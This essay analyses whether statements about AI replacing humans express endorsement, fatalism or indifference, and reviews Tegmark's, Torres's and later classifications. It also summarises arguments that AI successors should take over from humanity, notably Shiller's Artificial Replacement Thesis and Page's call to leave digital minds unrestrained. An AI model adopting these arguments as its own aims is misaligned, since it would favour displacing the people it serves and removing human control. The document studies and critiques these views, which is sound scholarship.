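# Endorsement, fatalism and indifference in statements about AI replacing humans

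## What "AI replacing humans" can mean, and the three stances toward it

Some researchers, company founders and commentators expect artificial intelligence to take over humans' work and perhaps their power to decide what happens, and perhaps eventually to end their existence. Some dread that future, some look forward to it, and some do not much mind either way. Their remarks tend to be short, so it can be unclear which attitude they hold.

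A hypothetical engineer says in an interview, "AI will succeed us, and that's fine." "Fine" could express endorsement (she thinks the successors will be better than we are and hopes they come), fatalism (she thinks nobody can stop them, so she has accepted it and quit trying) or indifference (she doesn't care whether people or machines inherit the planet). "Succeed" is also unclear, because she hasn't said what the machines will take over.

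### Tasks, control and existence

In its mildest sense, "AI replacing humans" means that machines take over human tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three schools, one of which, the "replacement doctrine", holds that AI will do some or most of the work people now do, faster and more cheaply. Its holders disagree about how far automation will go, and some expect humans to drop out of production almost entirely. But they all expect humans to survive and remain part of the economy, if only as owners of capital and as consumers. The paper places extinction and permanent disempowerment under a separate "extinction doctrine", whose adherents expect humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI. Disputes about endorsement and fatalism mostly concern these larger outcomes, and "replacement" without a qualifier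 means AI systems taking the place of humans, either in control of the future or altogether.

Humans could survive but no longer be in control. What this means depends on how control is defined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, enough disruption can make people lose control without any machine gaining it. That might be a disaster, but nothing would have replaced humans. The philosopher Adam Bales describes something closer to replacement, which he calls disenfranchisement. In Chin and colleagues' summary, this means that AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. People can also lose control at a low level without losing it at a higher one. For example, a country could let machines run its tax office and still write its own tax laws.

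By late 2026, the idea of deliberately letting AI replace humans in control had a name, "handoverism". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide the direction of the species. (Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic.) Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, distinguishes supporting a handover from welcoming extinction, because after a handover people would live on in comfort but no longer choose their civilization's course. A person can also plan for a handover without liking it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that most AI companies and their leaders know a handover is a bad and unwanted solution but have no better one. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

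AI replacing humans can also mean the end of the species. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes two forms of human extinction. Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. Final extinction occurs if the species also leaves no successors, such as genetically modified humanoids or superintelligent AIs. Replacement by AI in its strongest sense is therefore terminal extinction without final extinction. Someone can sincerely campaign against "human extinction" and mean only the final kind, so a listener can't tell from the phrase alone whether that person would mind being replaced. Torres accuses influential people in Silicon Valley of exploiting this ambiguity, though the accusation may not be fair to every speaker.

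This ambiguity can make even a direct question hard to answer. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an exchange in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated at length and said that many other questions were implicit in that one. When Douthat asked more bluntly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes, then described people transforming their hearts, minds and whole bodies. One possible explanation for the hesitation is that "endure" can mean "go on as we are" or "have some kind of future", and someone who wants radical transformation would answer those two questions differently.

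The vocabulary of replacement is hard to apply to people who want humans to be transformed. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that "AI successionism" covers only those who want autonomous machines, built from scratch, to displace us. Many others in Silicon Valley want posthumans who are altered versions of human beings, such as minds uploaded to computers, and some of them reject AI successionism outright. Torres also separates a "replacement view", on which biological humans should give way to the posthumans, from a "coexistence view", on which both should remain, and argues that coexistence would not last because humans would be useless to the posthumans and in their way. That prediction may be right, but it does not show that a person who hopes for coexistence hopes for extinction. Machines built from scratch are the clear case of replacement, while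 uploads are a borderline case that depends largely on whether the speaker regards an upload as a human who has survived.

Successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to succeed humanity, also takes different forms. One critic distinguishes "control successionism" from "experiential successionism". Control successionism is the view that human decisions and judgments should no longer steer the future. It has mild forms, such as handing parts of government to provably incorruptible AI systems, which the critic finds entirely reasonable. In its strong form, humans should not be choosing or valuing at all, even about their own lives. Experiential successionism is the view that a universe with no organic life, only AIs that have experiences, could have moral worth and could even be better than a human future. Someone can believe that such a universe could be good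 without preferring it. A person can also hold either view without the other. One person may want an AI to govern a world full of happy humans, while another thinks machine experience could matter as much as ours but still wants humans to stay in charge.

Readers can disagree about which of these a writer means. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, discusses an open letter in which the essayist Scott Alexander warned that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres reports that many people took Alexander to be advocating human disempowerment, but Torres takes him to favor extinction, though Alexander could have written that line without favoring either.

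### Where the word "successionism" comes from

Later writers credit the word "successionism" to Andrew Critch, an AI researcher. Critch (2024) introduced it "for lack of a better term" in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, which suggests that he coined it, though someone else may have used it earlier. He used it for the attitude that he expected to drive the gradual automation of industry up to the point where the economy could run without people. A successionist, in his sense, accepts that AIs will form new species, and also foresees and accepts that those species will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes.

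Critch used "accepts" broadly, so from its first appearance "successionism" covered both wanting replacement and not caring about it. Among the attitudes that can lead to successionism, he lists misanthropy, which may make a person want humanity gone, and the idea that AIs are humanity's children and may inherit from us as children do. He also lists egoism and shortsightedness, where people pursue their own goals and give little thought to what happens to everyone else. Later in the post he describes successionists as "roughly indifferent or even opposed to human survival".

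Soon afterwards, *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) added inevitability, describing successionist ideologies as ones that present the replacement of humanity as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable". Kulveit wants to explain why such ideas spread, and the combination may suit that purpose, since each of the three beliefs can relieve the discomfort of people who build AI and know the arguments that it is dangerous. But the description is too coarse for classifying an individual, because "desirable" is a value judgment, "inevitable" is a forecast, and a person can hold either one without the other.

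A reader's comment under *The Memetics of AI Successionism* comes closer to these three stances. The commenter compares attitudes to AI takeover with the ways people cope with death: acceptance (it is inevitable, so fighting it is pointless), denial, and positive reframing. Acceptance in this sense is close to fatalism, and positive reframing is close to endorsement. Denial is a poor match for indifference, though, since people may avoid a subject because they care a great deal about it.

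### Expectation, evaluation and concern

A person's stance toward AI replacing humans can be divided into three parts. *Expectation* is how likely they think replacement is and how much they think anyone can change that likelihood. *Evaluation* is whether they think replacement would be better than a human future, worse, or about as good. *Concern* is how much weight they give the question when deciding what to do.

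Believing that an outcome is likely is different from believing that it is inevitable, though people often confuse the two. Only inevitability gives a reason to stop trying to prevent it. Critch put the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at around 85%, but he asked readers to treat this as a conditional forecast that he would like them to change. He explained that he was building a healthcare company partly to change it himself, because he thought industries that serve humans help keep the economy providing for them.

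How someone judges an outcome depends on what they compare it with. Teslo recounts a conversation with an employee of a big AI lab about the permanent disempowerment of humanity under an AI ruler. "It's not my preferred outcome", he told her, but superintelligence could no longer be stopped and he saw no other place for humanity to end up. He added that it was still much better than his worst fear, that everyone might die. He ranks the loss of human control below some future he would have preferred and above extinction. Quoted alone, his last remark could make him look like an enthusiast. He may be a fatalist, since Teslo found that he sounded resigned, but his words don't show whether he had given up trying to influence the result.

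Concern is easy to overlook because people seldom state it. Someone may agree, if pressed, that replacement would be worse than a human future, but never let that belief affect how they vote or which job they choose.

The three stances can now be defined. *Endorsement* is preferring a future in which AI replaces humans to one in which humans continue. It is an evaluation and leaves expectation open, so a person can long for machine successors and doubt that they will ever arrive. If the preference holds only when the successors, or the way they take over, meet stated conditions, it is *conditional endorsement*. *Fatalism* is holding that replacement will come whatever anyone does, and giving up effort for that reason. This is an expectation together with a conclusion drawn from it, and it leaves evaluation open. *Indifference* is having no preference between replacement and human continuation,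 or not caring which happens. Here either the evaluation is a tie or the concern is close to nil. (Torres's "extinction neutralism" is a narrower relative: indifference to whether humans survive once successors exist.)

The definitions cover different parts of a stance, so one person can fit more than one of them. Someone can believe that replacement is unstoppable, do nothing about it, and be delighted. But fatalists who regret the replacement they expect are more useful for showing how fatalism differs from endorsement, because they are the ones listeners are liable to mistake for endorsers.

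A rough formula, offered only as an illustration, shows why the confusion is so easy. Let *H* be the value a person places on a human future and *R* the value they place on replacement. Let *d* be the amount by which they think some effort would lower the probability of replacement, *w* the weight they give the whole question, and *c* what the effort would cost them. The effort will seem worth making when

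*w* × *d* × (*H* − *R*) > *c*.

For the fatalist *d* is zero. For the indifferent person either *H* equals *R* or *w* is close to zero. For the endorser *H* − *R* is negative. Each of them will decline to work against replacement at any appreciable cost, and an onlooker who sees only the inaction cannot tell which term produced it. (Nor does inaction prove that a person holds any of these stances. Perhaps *c* is just too high.)

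### Two buttons and a piece of news

Thought experiments can help distinguish the terms. Torres uses one in the Truthdig article to characterize efilists, a fringe group who want all life to end, as people who would not hesitate to push a "big red button" that erased the world. The tests below are similar, but they are invented illustrations that no one has validated as survey questions. In each, replacement is five hundred years away, so nobody now alive stands to gain or lose by it. Otherwise a person with no view about humanity's future might press a button to save their own life.

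The first imaginary case is a button that takes no money or effort to press, has no side effects and is certain to prevent replacement, so in the formula *d* is one and *c* is zero. The regretful fatalist presses it, because his only reason for doing nothing was that nothing would work. The endorser does not, because her position never depended on replacement being inevitable. The indifferent person has no reason to press it or to refrain. A fatalist might object that no such button could exist, and he may be right, but the question is what he would want if it did. Someone who has said "it's coming anyway" for years and still would not press the button had some other reason for being at ease.

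An endorser and an indifferent person may both leave the prevention button alone, but a hypothetical button that hastens replacement by a century can distinguish them. The endorser has a reason to press it, although a conditional endorser will first want to know what the successors are like. The indifferent person still has no reason either way. The regretful fatalist refuses to press it, because if he thinks a human world is worth having, he will want the extra hundred years of it. His refusal is consistent with his fatalism, since the button changes only the date of replacement.

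Both buttons are flawed because they put one person in charge of everybody's future. An admirer of machine successors may think it wrong to impose them on others, and someone who dreads them may feel that even prevention is not theirs to decide. Suppose instead that reliable news arrives that replacement will never happen, so nobody has to choose. The endorser is disappointed, the regretful fatalist is relieved and also learns that he was mistaken, and the indifferent person is unaffected. The strength of the reaction also gives some indication of how much a person cares, whereas pressing a button requires no sacrifice, so even a faint preference is enough to make someone press. Someone who feels both strong relief and strong loss at the news is ambivalent, not indifferent.

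| Stance | Free button that surely prevents replacement | Free button that hastens it | News that it will never happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Leaves it alone | Presses, if any conditions are met | Disappointment |
| Fatalism, with regret | Presses | Leaves it alone | Relief and surprise |
| Indifference | No reason either way | No reason either way | Little or no reaction |

The answers also depend on the kind of replacement. A supporter of handover, of the sort Teslo describes, would press the prevention button to stop human extinction but not to stop AI from taking charge. Someone who objects only to final extinction would not press it in either case, provided that the AIs that outlived us counted as successors.

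## What Tegmark's categories and later classifications capture and miss

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) sorted experts' attitudes to advanced AI, seven years before Critch introduced the word "successionism". He thought the experts disagreed on two questions: when, if ever, machines will match and then surpass people at every cognitive task, and what that will mean for humanity. In a chart caption, he narrows the second question to whether it will be a good thing.

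### Tegmark's four groups

Tegmark's *digital utopians* expect human-level AI, most of them within twenty to a hundred years, and think it is virtually certain to be good. *Techno-skeptics* think superhuman AI is so hard to build that it won't arrive for hundreds of years, so they find it silly to worry now. Members of the *beneficial-AI movement* think it could well arrive this century and could turn out well or badly, and they want safety research now to improve the odds of a good outcome. *Luddites* are convinced the outcome will be bad and oppose AI. They appear only in the caption. Tegmark's main text describes the other three schools, which he thinks deserve a serious hearing because they include world-leading experts, and presumably he didn't think the Luddites met that standard.

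Tegmark's utopians and skeptics both think we shouldn't worry about AI, but for opposite reasons. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, one of the skeptics, compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark he was 100% sure that superhuman AI would not happen in Tegmark's lifetime. Google's co-founder Larry Page, whom Tegmark considers the most influential utopian, expected digital minds and thought they would turn out well. So a person who says "I'm not worried about AI" may think the machines will never arrive, or may be looking forward to them.

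There is another way not to worry, and a rough product shows where it fits. Let *p* be the chance a person gives to superhuman AI arriving, *q* the chance that it would then turn out badly, and *w*, as before, the weight they give the whole question. Their worry is roughly

*p* × *q* × *w*.

The skeptic is calm because *p* is close to zero, and the utopian because *q* is. Tegmark's two questions cover *p* and *q*, but someone can be just as calm because *w* is close to zero, even if she privately expects the same outcome as the Luddites.

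Tegmark warns that a reader who knows only Ng's remark about Mars may conclude that Ng doesn't care about AI safety. He writes that Ng does care, but gives priority to short-term problems because he thinks superhuman AI is a long way off. Still, none of Tegmark's four groups is meant for people who really don't care.

### The four claims inside digital utopianism

Tegmark's description of utopianism comes from a party that Elon Musk and his then wife gave in Napa Valley in July 2015. Page and Musk argued about AI into the early hours while a growing circle of guests looked on. Tegmark sums up Page's position as the view that the universe is evolving toward digital life, its "natural and desirable next step". On this view, things will almost certainly turn out well provided that people give digital minds their freedom instead of stopping or enslaving them. (The quoted wording is Tegmark's,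 though later writers have printed it as Page's own.)

Digital utopianism combines four claims: digital life is desirable (a value judgment), it is the natural next step (a claim about how the universe develops), the outcome will almost certainly be good (a forecast), and we should leave digital minds unrestrained (a policy). A person can accept or reject each claim separately, so digital utopianism is one of sixteen possible combinations.

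Someone can long for a universe full of digital minds and still expect the first attempts to go horribly wrong. That person might want strict controls on AI because so much depends on getting the successors right. Some successionists set related conditions. Chin and colleagues note that some explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to a digital species replacing humanity as we know it.

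Someone can believe that AI replacing humans is natural and still dread it, as people dread plagues. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down people's opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. In one, given by six speakers, AI outgrows its need for humans or is "simply" the next developmental stage, then becomes dominant on Earth and leaves people marginalized or obsolete. This is close to Page's "next step", yet the paper lists it on the pessimistic side. That listing doesn't prove that all six speakers regretted the prospect, since someone could follow the same reasoning and welcome the outcome.

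As for the forecast, a hospital director could be almost certain that advanced AI will be good because it will cure her patients. She might have no wish for digital life to inherit anything, and be appalled at the idea that her diagnostic software ought to be free. By "good" she would mean good for humans. The caption to Tegmark's chart also has the phrase "for humanity", but Tegmark doesn't specify in his summary of Page's position whom the outcome would be good for. If the welfare of digital minds counts, an outcome could be very good even with no humans left.

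The policy combines two separate positions, that we should not stop digital minds and that we should not enslave them. Someone who believes conscious machines would have rights may conclude that we must never enslave one and should never build one. Others may oppose restrictions for reasons unrelated to the value of digital life, such as distrust of whoever would enforce them. One of Page's worries was that "AI paranoia" would lead to a military takeover of AI.

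Page's stance that night is unclear. He thought that life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form, which sounds like endorsement but is compatible with wanting humans to carry on at home. When Musk asked why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything we care about, Page at times accused him of being "specieist", meaning that Musk treated some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon. Taken literally, that is a demand for equal treatment, which fits someone who thinks silicon minds matter as much as ours at least as well as someone who thinks they matter more.

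### People without a place in the scheme

Fatalists who expect a bad outcome don't fit any of Tegmark's four groups. They can't be utopians or skeptics. They share the Luddites' forecast but have given up opposing AI, and they don't share the beneficial-AI movement's belief that research done now improves the odds of a good outcome.

A remark by Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, is also hard to place. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes him as saying in 2015 that advanced AI would most likely "sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He expected AI to arrive and to end badly, and apparently favored building it anyway. He might have been joking, resigned or not much bothered. He might also have thought that safety work could improve the outcome, which would put him in the beneficial-AI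 movement, but the remark doesn't show that.

Tegmark puts people who want humans to flourish alongside AI in the same category as people who want AI to replace us. The hospital director is a digital utopian by the caption's definition, because she expects human-level AI and is nearly sure that it will be good, but not by the main text's definition, because she doesn't think digital life is the desirable next step. Elsewhere in the chapter Tegmark asks whether intelligent machines will "replace us, coexist with us or merge with us". That question would separate her from the successionists, but he doesn't use it to classify people.

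Tegmark's scheme still suits his purpose, which was to describe a dispute over whether to start safety research. In that dispute, it matters who is worried and whether the others are calm because they think advanced AI is far off or because they expect it to turn out well. The scheme becomes misleading when a reader takes "digital utopian" to mean "person who wants humans gone".

### Torres on what would be bad about extinction

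In a 2025 paper, Torres asks how bad it would be, and why, if superintelligent AI killed everyone on Earth, though Torres doubts that this will happen. The answer depends on a distinction between *Going Extinct*, the process, and *Being Extinct*, the condition afterwards, which is roughly the difference between dying and being dead. Almost everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short, but people disagree about whether Being Extinct would add anything.

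Torres classifies views of extinction by what Being Extinct adds to the badness of Going Extinct. On *equivalence views* it adds nothing, so extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. On *further-loss views* it makes extinction worse, because the absence of humans means the loss of something else, such as future happiness, art or unfinished science. On *pro-extinctionist views* it makes extinction less bad, because Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Torres imagines a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. The badness rises with the number of deaths, and when the last person dies it levels off on an equivalence view, jumps on a further-loss view and falls on a pro-extinctionist one.

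The views are easiest to tell apart when *G* is zero. Suppose that everyone freely decides not to have children and the species dies out. An equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in this, and most pro-extinctionists would welcome it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a further-loss theorist, wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

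The equivalence view is indifferent to Being Extinct, but someone who holds it can still care how extinction happens. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and still thinks we may have very strong reasons to do everything we can to avoid extinction, because the terror and pain of a violent end would be so great. Someone with that view would press the button that prevents replacement if the machines were going to kill us, but might not if people were simply going to stop having children and leave the planet to the machines.

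Many pro-extinctionists don't endorse replacement by AI, because they don't want anything to take our place. Torres's examples include David Benatar, who argues that it is better never to exist because existence brings pain, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants people to stop having children for the sake of the biosphere. The nineteenth-century philosopher Eduard von Hartmann hoped that science would find a way to end all life in the universe. None of them has an obvious reason to want machine successors, and anyone who thinks existence is a harm should be alarmed by the prospect of trillions of new minds that can suffer.

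Some people in the further-loss camp would disagree sharply with each other about replacement. Some may grieve for the singing, jokes and family celebrations that would disappear with us, and for them replacement by AI would be a disaster whatever the AI was like. Others may grieve for the future population of the universe, which some longtermists put at 10^58 or more. Most of those people would be digital, so replacement might be no loss on this view, provided the successors had lives worth living.

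Torres traces this problem to the ambiguity of "human extinction". If humanity is "Earth-originating intelligent life", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined it, a superintelligence that wiped out our species would itself count as humanity. Torres therefore limits the analysis to AI that would have no moral value. This keeps the paper manageable but excludes the case that endorsers care about most. Torres adds in a footnote that some further-loss views become pro-extinctionist if "humanity" is defined narrowly. Changing the definition could therefore move a person from one class to another without any change in their views.

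Torres uses "pro-extinctionist" more loosely in journalism. *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, which Torres wrote for Truthdig in 2024, describes a single group who "aren't bothered by the possibility of human extinction", some of whom hope to bring it about, and names Page as a member. But by the definitions in the 2025 paper, not being bothered suggests that *L* is zero, while hoping for extinction suggests that it is negative. The looser use also makes the group look much bigger. In a Truthdig article on the two kinds of extinction, Torres estimates that there are perhaps a few hundred efilists, then calls pro-extinctionism immensely influential because a form of it is closely tied to transhumanism, longtermism and accelerationism.

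### The TESCREAL label

Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined a broader label, TESCREAL, in 2023, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, so they grouped ideas by their influence on that effort.

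Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* explains the seven terms one by one, and they are different sorts of thing. Singularitarianism is the expectation that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term. Longtermism is the ethical view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations. Rationalism and effective altruism are communities. Extropianism, which is nearly the same as cosmism, comes closest to the subject of replacement, because extropians look forward to creating *or becoming* posthuman minds. That includes both successors who displace humans and successors who were once human.

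Brennan grants that the TESCREAL label has a use. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that an artificial general intelligence built with our current understanding would wipe out humanity, and he wants to halt AI research indefinitely. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it have blood on their hands. Torres and Gebru count both as TESCREALists. According to Brennan, the two men share assumptions that an outsider would find startling, such as that human minds aren't special and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to have much in common, and "liberal democracy" would be a good name for what they share.

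Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all the rest. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. This objection seems right, and it is decisive for classifying stances, because knowing that someone is a "liberal democrat" in the peasant's sense doesn't tell you how they vote. Torres could fairly reply that the belief about spreading across the stars is itself a value judgment that allows for nonhuman heirs. But Yudkowsky opposes the takeover he predicts, so a label that groups him with people who would welcome it can't indicate endorsement.

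Jacobin (2025), introducing an interview with Torres, calls tech titans "indifferent to humanity" and then describes many of them, from Thiel to Musk, as adherents of a worldview in which the replacement of humans by digital posthumans is progress. These descriptions are consistent in the everyday sense of "indifferent", since someone can care about posthumans but not about people. But someone who sees replacement as progress isn't indifferent to whether it happens. Musk is also an odd example, given that he spent that night in Napa Valley arguing against Page. David Price's phrase "cheerful apocalyptics" also blurs the distinction between indifference and endorsement as Landymore uses it. *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* applies it to people who are "pretty okay" with humanity being wiped out, under a headline about people who hope for it.

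### Classifications from 2026

The classifications that appeared in 2026 mostly sort people by what they expect. Amadori and colleagues distinguish their three doctrines by the scale and nature of the consequences each one anticipates. They concede that the boundaries sometimes blur and that many experts hedge between doctrines. A successionist who expects superintelligence to end the human species next decade would share the extinction doctrine's forecast with the people most desperate to prevent that outcome. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) classifies the reasons humanity might survive AI and uses the classification to roughly estimate the probability of doom. It argues that different survival stories call for different responses, which makes the scheme useful to someone deciding what to do, but it assumes that the reader wants humanity to survive.

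*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts people on two axes: how seriously they take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and the pace at which organizations change. People in the quadrant it calls technological determinism expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. Many AI chief executives are there, and so, to the authors' surprise, are some of the industry's strongest critics. Those critics are not fatalists, despite the quadrant's name, because they want to slow the improvement of AI, which implies they believe it can be slowed. They share the chief executives' belief about what superintelligence would do once it existed, which is a separate question from whether anyone can prevent it.

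Surveys of the public can produce groups that resemble Tegmark's but have little to do with AI replacing humans. Mays and Novozhilova (2026), in *AI humanizers, pragmatists, skeptics*, grouped 601 people by the abilities they thought AI should have. Their skeptics prefer AI with few human-like traits, while Tegmark's think superhuman AI is probably centuries away. A person could therefore be a skeptic in one scheme and not in the other.

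Guelfi (2026), in *Understanding Human Postures in Front of the AI Revolution*, replaces fixed categories with nine continuous scales: Optimism, Openness, Trust, Centralisation, Speed, Rationality, Control, Altruism and Transhumanism. These scales are better than Tegmark's categories at describing people who hold only some of Page's claims. For example, a person can score high on Transhumanism and low on Optimism, a combination Tegmark has no name for. But someone can be enthusiastic about transforming humans without wanting machines to replace them, and none of the nine scales clearly measures how much a person cares about the outcome or whether they think anyone can change it.

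| Scheme | Basis for sorting | Endorsement | Fatalism | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's four groups | When superhuman AI will come and whether it will be good | Among the utopians, beside people who want humans to flourish | No group | No group |
| Torres's three views | Whether the absence of humans would itself be bad | Pro-extinctionist or further-loss, depending on who counts as human | No group | Equivalence, if nobody suffers or dies early |
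| TESCREAL | Shared ideas and communities | Included, along with opponents of replacement | Not separated | Not separated |
| Amadori and colleagues | How much AI will change | Placed by forecast alone | Placed by forecast alone | Placed by forecast alone |
| *AI Survival Stories* | Why humanity might survive | No category | Only as a high probability of doom | No category |
| Kapoor and colleagues | AI's power to transform society, and the bottlenecks | Not separated | Close to technological determinism, beside people still resisting | Not separated |
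| Mays and Novozhilova | Abilities people want AI to have | No category | No category | No category |
| Guelfi | Nine continuous scales | Perhaps high Transhumanism | No clear scale | No clear scale |

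## Endorsement: wanting, welcoming and merely permitting AI successors

Endorsing replacement means preferring it to humans continuing, so someone can admire machine successors, and even want to build them, without endorsing replacement. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then carry on after we die. Parents take similar comfort in their children without wishing to die early to make way for them. Someone who accepts Danaher's argument has a reason to want heirs, but could still want humans to stay around for as long as possible.

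### Degrees of endorsement, and permission

People who do prefer replacement hold the preference with different force. Some work to bring it about. Their purpose matters, since an engineer who builds AI for the salary may hasten replacement as much as a colleague who longs for machine heirs. Other people hope for replacement but do nothing about it, perhaps because they have jobs and families to attend to. Others would welcome it only under conditions. If *R*⁺ is the value a person places on replacement that meets her conditions, *R*⁻ the value she places on replacement that doesn't, and *H*, as before, the value of a human future, then a conditional endorser holds that

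*R*⁺ > *H* > *R*⁻.

A person can sound enthusiastic about AI successors one day and alarmed the next without changing their mind, if interviewers ask about different kinds.

Someone can judge replacement permissible without endorsing it, because what people may do is a separate question from which outcome is better. A woman can think her brother is entitled to sell the family farm and still hope he keeps it. Similarly, someone can think that a future humanity would be within its rights to stop having children and leave the planet to machines, and still hope that it does not. Someone can also think that a machine future would be better but that nobody has the right to bring it about.

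The two buttons let one person decide for everybody, so a supporter of voluntary succession won't press the one that hastens replacement. Someone who merely permits succession won't press it either, and she may also leave the prevention button alone, in which case she looks just like someone who doesn't care. To distinguish these positions, suppose that everyone alive in five hundred years will vote on whether to make way for AI, and that the result will be unanimous. The supporter of voluntary succession hopes for a yes, the indifferent person doesn't hope for either result, and the woman with the brother hopes for a no but would respect a yes.

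Jan Kulveit's position is close to hers. He considers successionist ideologies false and dangerous, but in an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism* he allows that a far wiser future humanity might decide, after reflection, to hand over to AI. He contrasts this with a handover to "moloch", a nickname for destructive competition that nobody controls. One commenter thought he had conceded too much, guessing that most people would not want their descendants to dwindle to zero while AI prospered, even if human intelligence had reached its ceiling. They could both be right, since Kulveit was talking about what a wiser humanity might decide and the commenter about what people want now.

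### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that once we can create artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours, we should make way for them. His argument depends on five premises:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
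2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the defects of human beings, such as aging, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. Land, energy and materials are finite, and they would do more good supporting artificial creatures than supporting humans.
4. Humanity could come to an end at comparatively little cost to the people living through it.
5. Where we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist. (Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.)

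He concludes that when such creatures become possible, and use resources more efficiently than we do, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He rules out forcing extinction on living people and doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide. Humans could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. The final humans would have their artificial progeny for company.

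The argument does not come from dislike of people either. In a footnote, Shiller says that a stronger thesis is about as plausible, that we should replace all animal life on Earth as well, because wild animals suffer so much. He also compares his proposal to Julian Savulescu's Principle of Procreative Beneficence, which tells parents to select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller thinks the principle seems to favor having an artificial child if that is the best one available.

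Shiller assumes that an artificial mind would feel something. He admits that he can't properly defend this assumption, but he sketches a case for it. Engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do, and if the interactions of neurons control our behavior, then artificial parts in the right arrangement should behave as we do. We ascribe experiences to animals when they behave like us as a result of similar processes, and there would be pressure to treat machines the same way. Shiller finds it "very reasonable" to hold that we could never know whether we had created a conscious mind, but replies that this doesn't settle whether we should make way for minds that really were conscious. That seems right as a defense of his moral principle, but nobody could responsibly act on the Artificial Replacement Thesis without being able to tell whether the new creatures had lives worth making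 room for.

One objection is that even conscious artificial creatures might not have better lives than ours, because a life without obstacles or failure would be shallow. Shiller accepts that obstacles can improve a life, but points out that designers could include them. If it were good for artificial creatures to die, or to search for romantic love and usually fail through their own insecurities, we could make them that way. He thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have the ideal amount of misery, and notes that we don't teach children to be bad with money so that their later solvency will mean more. He also responds to the suggestion that we improve humans instead, arguing that it is probably easier to build a good mind from scratch than to repair a body that evolution didn't make easy to fix, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.

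A harder problem for the second premise comes from Shiller's own introduction. He describes futurists who worry about AI because creatures smarter than us may be difficult to predict and control, and he finds something selfish in their fear. But if we can't predict what such creatures will be like, we can't count on them to be kind, wise and emotionally stable. Shiller can answer that he is only assuming we will be able to give them these traits, and that his thesis applies only once we can. This answer defends the argument, but it means the thesis doesn't apply to any AI whose character its makers don't control.

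The third premise requires comparing value across kinds of being. If a given amount of energy produces more well-being in an artificial creature than in a human, total well-being is greatest when none of that energy goes to humans, which favors having no humans at all. A critic can object that no common scale exists for comparing a human's joy with the joy of something with a quite different mind. Perhaps the best reply is that people already make rougher comparisons of this kind. Shiller supposes that a gorilla or a giant panda may have a less valuable life than the average human, and most of his readers would probably agree. Those who agree have already compared lives across species, and the argument requires only a large gap in value, not an exact measurement.

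Another objection is that humans may be valuable in ways that no measure of well-being captures. Kulveit suggests that some of what we value may be too subtle for explicit arguments, and that replacing humanity could irreversibly destroy things we don't yet understand. Shiller considers two candidates for such value, diversity and naturalness. He argues that artificial creatures could be more varied than humans, and that humans have been terrible for the variety of other species. Machines can't be natural by definition, but he thinks it ad hoc to make naturalness a chief virtue. He has no real answer to the objection that humans may have value nobody has identified yet, and he admits that there may be something he hasn't sufficiently considered. He also says that we could keep "a token number" of humans in small communities for diversity's sake, which turns his case for extinction into a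 case for shrinking humanity to a remnant.

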